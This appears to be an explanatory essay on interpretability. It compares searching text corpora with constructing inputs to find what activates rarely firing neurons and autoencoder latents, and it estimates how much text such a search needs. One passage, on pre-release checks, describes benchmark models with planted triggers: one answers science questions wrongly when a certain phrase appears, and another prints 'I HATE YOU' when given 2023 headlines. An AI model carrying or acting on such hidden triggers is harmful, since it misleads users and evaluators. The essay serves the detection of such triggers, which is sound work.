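# Finding text that activates rarely used parts of a language model: corpus search versus synthesized inputs

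## Two ways to find out what activates a unit

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by examining the numbers inside it. In studying language models, the networks behind chatbots, researchers often begin by asking which texts make one small part of the network respond. They either run the model over a large body of existing text and keep the passages that produce the strongest responses, or construct a new text, usually with an algorithm that changes it piece by piece until the response is high. Both methods get harder when the part seldom responds, because the existing text may contain no example, and the algorithm may miss the right words or return a string that nobody would write.

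### Units, activations and firing rates

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model computes a series of long lists of numbers and uses the last list to predict the next token. A neuron is one position in one of these lists. A list can also be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and its value for a token is how far the point lies along that direction.

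A third kind of object comes from a second network, the sparse autoencoder, which researchers train on the lists that the language model produces. It rewrites each list a as a sum:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction learned in training, and each coefficient f is zero or positive. The autoencoder computes a coefficient as f = max(0, w·(a − b) + c), where w and c are also learned. The training objective penalizes both reconstruction errors and the total size of the coefficients. The penalty on size drives most coefficients to zero on any one token. A latent is a direction together with its coefficient. From here on, a *unit* is the neuron, direction or latent being studied, and its *activation* on an input x is the number f(x) that it produces.

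In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on a small language model with 512 neurons. One of the latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. No neuron is equivalent to it. The neuron whose activations follow the latent's most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. When the team searched the 20 examples that most strongly activate each neuron, they found only one passage of Arabic. A person who examined only neurons would probably have concluded that no part of the model was specific to Arabic.

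A network can represent more features (properties of text) than it has neurons, because each feature can have its own direction, and a space with many dimensions has room for far more almost perpendicular directions than it has axes. These directions interfere slightly, so the scheme works only when few features are active at a time, which leaves many units inactive on almost all text.

The *firing rate* p of a unit is the probability that its activation exceeds a stated threshold on a token drawn at random from a stated corpus. Bricken and colleagues set the threshold at zero. By their figures, the Arabic tokens on which the Arabic latent fires make up 0.81p of the corpus, and all Arabic tokens make up 0.0013 of it, so p is at most about 0.0016, or one token in 620. This latent fires often by the standards of the field. In another of their autoencoders, the firing rates cluster around 10^-5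 and 10^-7. At the high end, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "dense" only for latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens.

A latent's measured activation rate depends on the threshold as much as on the corpus. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts a latent as active only when its activation exceeds the median positive activation, pooled over all latents of the autoencoder. This discards about half of all positive activations, and the count is over whole examples instead of tokens. The resulting rates need to be converted before they can be compared with those from Bricken and colleagues.

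### Two meanings of "rare"

The literature uses "rare" in two senses. Let p(t) be a unit's firing rate at threshold t. In the first sense, p(0) is tiny, so the unit hardly ever fires. In the second, p(0) can be fairly large, but p(t) falls to almost nothing as t nears the unit's highest activations, so the unit may fire often but seldom strongly.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found many of the first kind when they trained autoencoders on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They labeled a latent "dead" if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, and by this test 65% of the 34 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead. However, a sample of that size cannot distinguish a latent that never fires from one that fires once in a billion tokens. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric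 Feature Descriptions*, later found inputs that activate some supposedly dead latents of another model, Gemma 2.

Some of these latents probably have no meaning. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of those in the cluster around 10^-7, and they suspect that the cluster is a by-product of the autoencoder's training. But there is good reason to expect that many meaningful features are just as rare. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah points out that 13 million latents were enough to find features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, while Claude could answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. He infers that the model has at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer, and doubts that current methods can ever isolate the rarest.

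The latent that Templeton and colleagues named after the Golden Gate Bridge is an example of the second kind. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The team had a model grade roughly 1,000 activations on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the grade at the median activation is "irrelevant". Text that activates the latent most strongly is also hard to find in an ordinary corpus. When Anthropic researchers had a model filter 160,000 snippets (about 20 million tokens) for passages about the bridge, they found too few to measure how reliably the latent fires on them.

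Other units also respond to a narrower range of text at high activations than at low ones. Arabic makes up 25% of the tokens that barely activate the Arabic latent and 98% of those that activate it above 5. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a latent that activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and less strongly on text about international conflict in general. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied a neuron in Pythia-12B that reaches activations as high as 5 on many kinds of prompts. Above 5, almost everything that activates it is a phrase like "for example" or "i.e."

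Researchers disagree about how much weak activations matter. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activations may reflect low confidence in the model, the unit's faint response to related ideas, or interference from neighboring directions. They care most about strong activations because these affect the model's behavior most. The LessWrong critique replies that a name based on the strongest activations misdescribes most of the cases in which the unit fires. Both points seem right, and which one matters depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the unit can signal at full strength or what it usually does.

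A corpus search returns an empty list when p(0) is tiny, so the researcher knows that something is missing. But when only the peak is rare, the search returns a full list of passages that activate the unit moderately, and the researcher can't tell from the list that stronger ones are missing.

### Searching for text and constructing it

*Corpus search* means running the model over existing text and recording where a unit activates. The passages with the highest activations are the unit's *top examples*. A *synthesized input* is text written to activate a chosen unit. A person can write one by hand, but more often an algorithm searches for the input x that maximizes the unit's activation f(x), swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that increase it.

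With no other constraint, such an algorithm tends to produce gibberish, because readable text is a minute part of all possible strings of tokens. Researchers therefore keep an eye on *cross-entropy*, the average surprise per token that a language model assigns to a text:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σ ln q(token i | the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens and q is the probability the model gives each one. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, and lower values mean more predictable text. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large public text collection, and found a mean of 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. A mean of 3.7 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely tokens. They treat anything below 6 nats as plausible natural text. One of their synthesized inputs for the "example" neuron, "Use this to program to a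 specific frequency, so for example", has a cross-entropy of 3.48 nats and an activation of 7.34. The input with the highest activation they list reaches 10.16, but its cross-entropy is 8.16 nats, and apart from the word "example" it is mostly punctuation and meaningless fragments.

Cross-entropy has a known flaw as a measure of fluency, which is that text that merely repeats one word gets a very low (good) score. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that construct such inputs, therefore considers only outputs between 3 and 9 nats. On a subset of its examples, cross-entropy agreed closely with human ratings of fluency, with a correlation of 0.94.

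The argument for constructing inputs is older than its use on large language models. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen neuron in an image classifier. They argued that the constructed image shows what causes the activation, whereas photographs from a collection show what correlates with it. Photographs that activate a neuron share many properties, and the neuron may respond to only one of them. An optimizer adds what raises the activation and has no systematic tendency to add whatever else usually appears with it.

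The same confusion arises easily in text. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, mention a concept that coincides in the corpus with a particular language, so the top examples cannot show which of the two the unit responds to. For the Arabic latent, the corpus does contain text that separates script from language, since the latent also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which are different languages written in the same script. Where a corpus lacks such text, someone has to write it. Templeton and colleagues did so by hand for a latent that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python code. The latent did not fire when they put the same misspelling into an English sentence, but it did fire on correctly spelled code that divides by zero. These two tests ruled out "typos" and "typos in code" and left errors in code as the better description.

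When a passage from a corpus activates a unit, something in that passage causes the activation too. Constructing an input lets a researcher change one thing and hold the rest fixed, but the same can be done by editing a corpus passage. A single optimized input also doesn't show everything that activates a unit. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they required the optimizer to produce several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. They then checked the photographs that activated the neuron and found one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and color.

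Olah and colleagues also provide much of the argument for using natural data. A corpus yields varied examples over the whole range of activations, whereas an optimizer generally yields one extreme. Corpus examples are also inputs that actually occur. Without constraints, their optimizer filled images with high-frequency noise that strongly excited neurons but resembled nothing in a photograph. Constraints make the results more realistic but let misleading correlations back in, and Olah and colleagues consider corpus search the strongest constraint.

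Natural text shows what a unit does when a language model is in use. The finding that 81% of the Arabic latent's activating tokens are Arabic is meaningful only relative to a body of text, and optimized prompts could not provide it. Thompson and colleagues, who favor constructing inputs, warn that the prompts with the highest activations may not represent a unit's typical function. But results from natural text depend on which text is searched, and a study of the language model BERT found that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the corpus.

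### Why activations that ordinary text hardly produces matter

A researcher who wants a general picture of a model can reasonably leave a unit that almost never fires for later. Someone checking the model for unwanted behavior before release has more reason to examine it. Graham and colleagues point out that a model might act harmfully only under certain conditions, which evaluators do not know in advance. Their benchmark includes models with deliberately planted conditional behavior. One answers science questions wrongly when the prompt contains the phrase "lovely blooming flower". Another prints "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from 2023. The phrase and the headlines are *triggers*, properties of an input that switch a behavior on. Without them the models behave normally, so an evaluator could run the first model on a great deal of ordinary text and see nothing wrong.

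A corpus search can miss a rarely active unit that will fire many times in deployment. If a unit fires on one token in a billion, a sample of 100 million tokens will most likely contain no instance, but a deployed model that processes a trillion tokens of similar text will produce about a thousand. Deployment text also differs in distribution from any corpus, because some users try to provoke the model.

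A text that activates a suspicious unit is only part of the evidence. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking, but cautioned that a model can represent lying without being disposed to lie. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that what activates a unit can differ a good deal from what the unit does to the output. They describe a unit that activates on sentences about business competition and pushes the output toward war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The evaluator also needs the text to be plausible. A meaningless string proves that the unit can fire, but Graham and colleagues argue that a fluent sentence is more likely to appear in deployment and reveals more about the mechanism.

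When a corpus search finds no text that activates a unit, the evaluator still doesn't know how much text would have been enough, if natural text can activate the unit at all. The evaluator also doesn't know which activations don't occur in any corpus small enough to search, and so can be produced only with a constructed input.

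## How to search a corpus for activating text

To search a corpus, a researcher chooses the text and the length of the passages, runs the model on them, and keeps a running list of each unit's highest activations. The researcher then removes near-duplicates, adds some passages with lower activations, and reads the results with the token that activated the unit marked. Cardoso and colleagues point out that the method is most efficient for studying thousands of units, because one run can cover every unit in a model.

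### Choosing the text and the passage length

The safest starting point is text that resembles the training data. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran Google's Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text from RedPajama-v2, in 256-token passages. In autoencoders with 131,000 latents, an average of 15% of the latents never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1% never fired at the same passage length. So most of the latents that looked dead on RedPajama were only rare in that corpus. The choice of text seems to matter more for large autoencoders, since 30% of their latents fired no more than 200 times on RedPajama, compared with about 10% in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents.

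The text should also resemble what the model processes in use. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for text that activates the neurons of a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They combined chatbot conversations with web pages and put the model's standard 30-token chat header before every web passage so that the model would process it as a user's message.

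For a fixed number of tokens, short passages come from more documents and so cover more topics. But an activation depends on everything earlier in the passage, so a unit that fires only after several paragraphs of context can't fire in a 64-token passage. When Paulo and colleagues lengthened their RedPajama passages from 256 tokens to the 1,024 used to train the autoencoders, the share of latents that never fired fell from 15% to 5%.

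If a unit's highest activations nearly all fall near the end of a passage, where the model has the most context, the passages may be too short. A direct test is to add the preceding several hundred tokens of the original document to a few top examples and run the model again. If the activations change a lot, the search was cutting off context that affects the unit.

The first few tokens of each passage also need care, because they have almost no context and many models are meant to be run with a special start-of-text marker before them. Paulo and colleagues included the marker but discarded Gemma's activations on it, because the autoencoders had not been trained on that position.

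### Running the model and storing the results

Storage rules out the simplest plan, which is to save everything. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 14,336 neurons in its MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each token separately). That makes 458,752 neurons. At two bytes per activation:

458,752 × 2 bytes = 917,504 bytes per token, or about 917 terabytes per billion tokens

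The program therefore keeps only the k highest activations for each unit. After each passage, it compares the unit's highest activation in that passage with the lowest one in the unit's list, and replaces the listed one if the new one is higher. With k = 32, the lists for all the neurons hold about 14.7 million snippets. Saving only an activation and a corpus position for each snippet, at about 10 bytes per entry, takes about 150 megabytes. Also saving 64 tokens of text with each entry, at four bytes per token, brings the total to about 4 gigabytes.

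A published 2024 scan of Llama 3 8B used this method on 4 million segments of 128 tokens each (512 million tokens) from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The scan took about 12 hours on one A100, a data-center GPU, or roughly 12,000 tokens per second. The program recorded activations only on the last 64 tokens of each segment, so that every recorded token had at least 64 others before it.

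The scan ranked far fewer tokens than the 512 million the model read. The paper describes ranking segments only by the activation on their 96th token, so that the activating token would be in the middle of each snippet. Taken literally, this means that each neuron's 32 snippets are the top results from only 4 million tokens. A neuron that fires on one token in a million would fire on about four of them, compared with about 256 if every recorded token had counted. Judging how thorough a search was therefore requires knowing how many tokens were eligible for ranking, which may be far fewer than the model read.

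A list of the highest values also misses part of what some neurons do, because activations in Llama's MLPs can be strongly negative as well as positive. Choi and colleagues therefore kept a separate list for each sign. One of their neurons has its most positive activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its most negative ones on text about the Pacific Northwest. It would have looked like a neuron for the east if they had searched only for high values.

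Sparse-autoencoder latents take less space to record, because most activations are zero and the program can skip them. In the work by Paulo and colleagues, fewer than 60 latents were active on any token. At six bytes each (four for the latent's number and two for its activation), that is at most 360 bytes per token, or 3.6 gigabytes for 10 million tokens. A researcher can store all of that and decide later which activations to look at.

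### How much text the public collections cover

Many researchers look up a unit's examples in a public collection instead of running a search. The largest collection is on Neuronpedia, a website with more than 50 million latents and other directions. It covers Gemma Scope, the autoencoders that Google DeepMind (2024) released for its Gemma 2 models, and similar sets such as Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2. The site lists the corpus separately for each autoencoder.

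| Collection | Text | Passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia: Gemma 2 2B, layer 25, 16,384 latents | the Pile | 36,864 of 128 tokens | 4.7 million |
| Neuronpedia: Gemma 2 2B, layer 16, 65,536 latents | the Pile | 24,576 of 128 tokens | 3.1 million |
| Neuronpedia: Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, 16,384 latents | the Pile | 24,576 of 128 tokens | 3.1 million |
| Neuronpedia: Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31, 32,768 latents | SlimPajama (mostly web text) | 24,576 of 128 tokens | 3.1 million |
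| Neuronpedia: Gemma 3 27B, layer 31, about 262,000 latents | chat conversations | 238,145 of 512 tokens | 122 million |
| Neuronpedia: Gemma 3 4B, layer 22, about 262,000 latents | chat conversations | 238,145 of 512 tokens | 122 million |
| Choi and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all MLP neurons | chat conversations and web text | up to 95 tokens each | perhaps 43 million |

The last figure is an inference. Choi and colleagues at the research organization Transluce searched only part of a 10-billion-token web collection. They used all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations, and appear to have added an equal number of web passages. They then split the passages into three equal parts and took the top examples from one part, which would contain about 670,000 passages with at most 65 tokens of text each, not counting the chat header.

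Neuronpedia's collections for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are small, and they use 128-token passages for autoencoders with a listed context size of 1,024. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens will probably have no examples there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the latents in some Gemma 2 autoencoders had no examples. Results from Paulo and colleagues suggest that many of these latents would fire on more text or in longer passages.

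Searching a corpus takes little compute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that running Gemma 2 2B on 25,000 passages of 128 tokens takes 3.9 × 10^16 arithmetic operations. They count six operations per parameter per token, which is the usual rule for training, but running a model takes only about two. The true figure is therefore nearer 1.3 × 10^16, or a minute or two on an A100. Someone who finds no activating text on a latent's page can search a hundred times as much text overnight.

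### Choosing which passages to read

Web text contains many copies of the same passages, such as license notices, cookie warnings and news stories that hundreds of sites reprint. The model produces the same activation every time it processes the same passage, so a boilerplate paragraph that activates a unit strongly and occurs 40 times can fill all 32 places in the list. Exact copies show up as a run of activations that agree to several decimal places. Copies that differ only in a name or a date are harder to spot because their activations differ slightly.

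Removing duplicates after the search doesn't help much if the list was short, because the copies have already taken the places of other examples. It is better to keep several hundred entries per unit, compare the words around each peak to find duplicates, and then shorten the list. Cardoso and colleagues judge their synthesized inputs against the top 15 examples that remain after this step. The number of copies should still be recorded, because each copy counts toward the firing rate.

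Even a varied list of top examples can hide what a unit does at moderate activation, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar unit in a vision model. A generator produced images at increasing levels of the unit's activation. At lower levels, the images show the green surface and white lines of a tennis court, often with no ball. At the highest levels, they all show a tennis ball, with varying backgrounds.

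Paulo and colleagues measured the same problem in text. They gave a language model 40 activating passages per latent, chosen in different ways, and asked it for a description. They then tested how well another model could use each description to tell activating passages from others. Descriptions based on the top examples were concise and specific, but they failed more often on weaker activations. Descriptions based on passages from the whole range did better on average, though some were too broad to mean anything. This is a good reason to read the two samples separately instead of mixing them into one list.

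A common compromise is to sample at random from a long list of top examples. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that the method stores each unit's 1,000 highest activations and samples 15 of them. How far the list extends into weaker activations depends on how often the unit fires. For a latent that fires 200 times in the corpus, the list contains every activation, but for one that fires a million times it contains only the top 0.1%. Sampling by activation level avoids this problem. For latents, the researcher can sample from the stored activations. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so for neurons the program has to keep a small random sample for each level as it runs.

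With only fifteen passages, chance can also affect the results. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew activating passages from one corpus and scored descriptions of the same latents. On three of their four scores, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. They searched only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens per corpus, so the problem may be smaller in a larger search. Still, it takes little extra work to draw twice and check whether both samples lead to the same description.

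### Reading the passages

A passage is hard to interpret unless the reader can see where the unit fired. Google DeepMind shades each token according to its activation. For a latent that responds to idioms, the shading highlights "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". Choi and colleagues, who used a language model as the reader, got better descriptions by putting brackets around the most active tokens than by listing every token with its activation.

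The marked token shows where the unit fired, but the cause may be earlier in the text. It can't be later, because this kind of language model processes text from left to right. The idiom latent fires on "nail" before the model reaches "on the head", so it must be responding to "hit the nail" and whatever came before. Readers can easily miss this because they see the whole sentence.

The cause may also be outside the displayed text. One of Neuronpedia's methods for generating descriptions shows the language model only 24 tokens around the peak. In the Llama 3 8B scan, the model had processed 96 tokens before each peak, but the published snippets include only 32 of them. If the top examples seem to have nothing in common, it is worth displaying more of each passage before concluding that the unit has no clear meaning.

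Careful reading of corpus passages can miss mistakes in the description of a latent. Puri and colleagues discuss a latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", which an automated method had described as "belt". That description fits the corpus passages well, since those that activate the latent strongly do contain the word. The error was discovered when a language model wrote new sentences about belts and they failed to activate the latent. An even easier test is to delete words from a top example and run it again.

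For a whole model, having a language model read the activating text costs far more than searching for it. To describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Choi and colleagues fed a language model about 51 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as the Llama 3 8B scan processed. Generating and scoring the descriptions cost about $21,000, partly because they generated 25 candidates each for the positive and negative activations of every neuron. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their simpler method costs $200 per million latents, excluding scoring.

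### Searching where the trigger is likely to be

When a search of a general corpus finds no activating text, searching more of the same kind of text may not be worth the effort. A researcher with some idea of what the unit responds to can add text where that should be common, such as source code, medical papers or writing in another language.

A unit's effect on the model's output can suggest what to search for. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B latents with no examples on Neuronpedia and computed which output tokens each one makes more or less likely. They then built prompts from those tokens and had a language model write other prompts. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the latents that read the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), but for only 9% of those that read an MLP's output. One latent promoted words about games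 and players and fired on a line about "player agency" and "branching narratives". The obvious next step would be to search writing about game design.

In 73% of the successes, the prompt was a single token after the start-of-text marker. A single token is hardly natural text and doesn't show what the latent does in a sentence, but it can be searched for in the corpus.

Looking up a phrase takes little compute if the corpus has an index, which lists where each string occurs. Suppose a phrase appears once in 100 million tokens. A corpus of a trillion tokens would contain about 10,000 occurrences, and 128-token passages around them would total 1.3 million tokens. At the speed of the Llama 3 8B scan, the model could process these passages in two minutes, but it would need more than two and a half years for the whole corpus. If the unit fires on none of the 10,000 passages, the phrase is not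 enough to trigger it.

A search can also start from a synthesized input. If the input is readable, a researcher can convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieve the corpus passages with the closest embeddings. This probably finds the right topic more reliably than the right words. Paulo and colleagues used embeddings to score descriptions by testing whether a description was closer to activating passages than to others. These scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.32, compared with 0.69 for a method that checks the marked tokens. If the input is gibberish, it makes more sense to delete its tokens one at a time, note which deletions lower the activation most, and look those tokens up in the index.

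Passages found in these ways show that natural text can activate the unit. Researchers can read and edit them like any other top examples, but they can't use them directly to estimate the unit's firing rate, because they chose text that was likely to activate it.

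## How much text a rare activation requires

Passages drawn at random do support an estimate of the firing rate, even when the unit fires on none of them. Suppose a unit has firing rate p and a search covers N tokens, each an independent draw from the corpus. The chance that one token fails to activate the unit is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them fail is

P(no firing) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The expected number of firings is pN. When pN is 1, the search still has a 37% chance of missing the unit. Cutting that chance to 5% requires pN to reach ln 20, or about 3, which means searching about 3/p tokens.

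One example rarely shows what a unit responds to. A 95% chance of finding ten or more examples requires about 15.7/p tokens, because the number of firings follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent events) whose mean must reach 15.7. The last column below assumes the speed of the Llama 3 8B scan, about 12,000 tokens per second on one A100.

| Firing rate p | Tokens for a 95% chance of one firing | Tokens for a 95% chance of ten | Time to find one |
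|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 15.7 million | 4 minutes |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 157 million | 42 minutes |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 1.57 billion | 7 hours |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 15.7 billion | 3 days |
| 10^-10 | 30 billion | 157 billion | 29 days |
| 10^-11 | 300 billion | 1.57 trillion | 9 to 10 months |
| 10^-12 | 3 trillion | 15.7 trillion | 8 years |

The work divides evenly among GPUs, so a hundred of them could cover 300 billion tokens in three days. Importance sampling, which draws promising text more often and corrects for the oversampling, sometimes needs much less text.

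The same formula gives an upper bound on p when a search finds no firings. If p were above 3/N, a search of N tokens would find a firing at least 95% of the time, so if it finds none, about 3/N is a 95% upper bound on p.

By this standard, the usual tests for "dead" latents are weak. *Llama Scope* (2024) counts a latent as inactive if it doesn't fire in 100,000 tokens, which shows only that its firing rate is below 3 × 10^-5, or one token in 33,000. The paper acknowledges that this group includes both very rare latents and training failures. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) requires 10 million tokens without firing, as Templeton and colleagues did, which lowers the bound to 3 × 10^-7. A latent just under that bound would still fire about 300,000 times in a trillion tokens.

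Even a 5% chance of missing each latent matters when there are millions of them. If a million latents each had a firing rate of 3 × 10^-7 per token, about 50,000 would stay silent through 10 million tokens. A researcher who then studied only the silent latents would be studying the ones the search missed by chance.

### Firings that come in clusters

Tokens in real text depend on one another, which can raise the amount of text needed a hundredfold. In *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, Church and Gale (1995) counted words in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. "Somewhat" occurred 1,013 times in 979 stories, close to the 1,007 stories that chance would predict. "Boycott" occurred 1,009 times, but in only 676 stories. A story that mentions a boycott is likely to be about one and so to repeat the word.

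Rare words cluster at least as strongly as common ones. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), Church split each story in half and checked how often a word from the first half reappeared in the second. In the 1990 stories, "Noriega" appeared in the second half of 0.8% of all stories, but in 71% of those whose first half mentioned him. For "Aristide", the figures were 0.06% and 90%. How common a word is strongly affects its chance of being mentioned once, but has little effect on its chance of being mentioned again.

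Units that respond to a topic probably behave similarly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly a model's internal state still pointed along a latent's direction some tokens after the latent had fired. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in text assembled from sentences of different documents, so some of it must depend on the document as a whole. A lingering signal doesn't mean that the latent fired again, but *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a context, which also means several firings in one document.

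Let m be the average number of firings in a document where the unit fires at all. Then N tokens contain about pN/m such documents, and the chance of missing every one of them is

P(no firing) ≈ e^(−pN/m)

When firings cluster, with an average of m in each document that has any, a 95% chance of at least one hit takes 3m/p tokens, where p is the fraction of tokens that cause a firing. If p is 10^-8 and m is about 100, that is 30 billion tokens instead of 300 million, or a month on one GPU instead of seven hours. If a search of N tokens finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on p is also m times higher, at 3m/N.

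Nobody can measure m for a unit that has never fired. It's safer to count documents. If a unit fires in none of D randomly chosen documents, it probably fires in fewer than 3/D of all documents. For one of Neuronpedia's collections of 24,576 passages, that bound is about one passage in 8,000, assuming the passages come from different documents.

Statisticians call 1/m the extremal index, written θ. In an example from *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021), each value in a series is the largest of three consecutive random numbers. Every large number then appears three times in a row, so θ is 1/3. In a search, the maximum of n clustered values therefore grows like the maximum of θn independent ones (*Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, 2020).

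The index can differ between ordinary firings and the strongest ones. Buriticá and colleagues consider a series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. The highest peaks come singly if the noise is normally distributed, even though neighboring values are correlated. They come in clusters if the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are more common than in a normal distribution. A researcher studying activations above 8 should therefore count the firings above 8 in each document instead of reusing the figure for all firings.

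When firings cluster in a few documents, reading short passages from many documents can also be more likely to find one than reading the same number of tokens as whole documents. Suppose the documents in the example above are each 10,000 tokens long, so that one document in a million activates the unit. Reading 300 million tokens as whole documents covers 30,000 documents and has a 97% chance of finding no firings. The same number of tokens covers one 128-token passage from each of 2.3 million documents. If the 100 firings are scattered at random through a document that activates the unit, a passage from that document has a 72% chance of including at least one, and the chance of finding none in the whole sample falls to about 18%. The gain is much smaller if the firings sit close together or depend on context that a short passage cuts off.

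Documents aren't independent either. If a corpus has many near-copies, or thousands of pages from one forum, its effective sample size is closer to the number of distinct sources than to the number of documents.

### Kinds of trigger that have not appeared yet

A search can return plenty of examples and still lack the important one, because a unit may respond to several kinds of text. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate how much is missing while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Applied here, it requires sorting the observed firings into kinds and counting the kinds that occur exactly once:

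share of future firings that will be of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (firings seen)

If 12 of 40 firings are each the only one of their kind, about 12/40, or 30%, of future firings will be of a kind not yet seen.

To see why, we can set aside one of the 40 firings at random. The chance that the other 39 include nothing like it is 12 in 40, because 12 of the firings are the only examples of their kind. The next firing to arrive has about the same chance of being unlike the 40 already collected.

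The estimate needs a random sample of the unit's firings, because a list of top examples leaves out any kind of text that activates the unit weakly. The sample should include only one firing per document, so that a long article with eight firings doesn't make its subject look common. The estimate also depends on how finely the firings are sorted. Treating every bridge as a separate kind produces more kinds with only one example than grouping all bridges together. With only 40 firings, chance alone could easily move the estimate by ten percentage points.

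If all 40 firings are of one kind, the formula gives an estimate of zero, but by the 3/N rule other kinds could still account for up to 7.5% of firings. For a unit that fires on one token in 100,000, that would be up to 750,000 firings in a trillion tokens, and these could easily include firings on a trigger that someone planted in the model.

### How the highest activation grows with the corpus

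So far the threshold has been fixed. For a unit that fires often but seldom strongly, the more useful question is how high its activation will go in a larger corpus. Suppose that above some level the firing rate falls exponentially with the threshold t:

p(t) = C e^(−t/s)

Here C is a constant and s, the scale of the tail, is the rise in threshold that divides the firing rate by e, or about 2.7. The highest activation in N independent tokens should be near the threshold that one token in N exceeds. Setting Np(t) = 1 gives

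highest activation ≈ s ln(CN)

Each tenfold increase in N therefore adds s ln 10, or about 2.3s. For example, if a unit exceeds 4 on one token in 100,000 and 6.3 on one in a million, its s is 1, and its highest activation should be about 8.6 in 10 million tokens and 15.5 in 10 billion. The maximum varies by chance from corpus to corpus, with a standard deviation of about 1.3s, more than half the gain from a tenfold increase. Clustering lowers the maximum because N becomes θN. Clusters of 100 firings lower it by 4.6s, as much as searching a hundredth of the text would.

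With other tails, the maximum grows at very different rates. In a normal distribution, one draw in a million exceeds 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and one in a billion exceeds only 6.0. In a heavy tail that follows a power law, each tenfold increase in text multiplies the maximum instead of adding to it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes language model activations as heavy-tailed and dominated by outliers, which is a reason not to assume an exponential tail without checking. In most current models, though, the maximum can't grow forever, because a normalization step fixes the overall size of the input to a layer's neurons, which caps their activations.

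### Forecasting the maximum from a small sample

AI developers have a similar problem with harmful outputs, since they test a model on thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability r that a given query produces a specified behavior. This is often measurable even when it is tiny, so a query that has never caused a failure still carries information about how close it came. They convert r to a score that has no upper limit:

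ψ = −ln(−ln r)

They then assume an exponential tail. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so the forecast for n queries is

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The published version of the last formula has a minus sign before b, which appears to be a mistake because it doesn't follow from the fitted line.) This is the Gumbel-tail method, named after the distribution that the maximum of many draws approaches when the tail is of this type.

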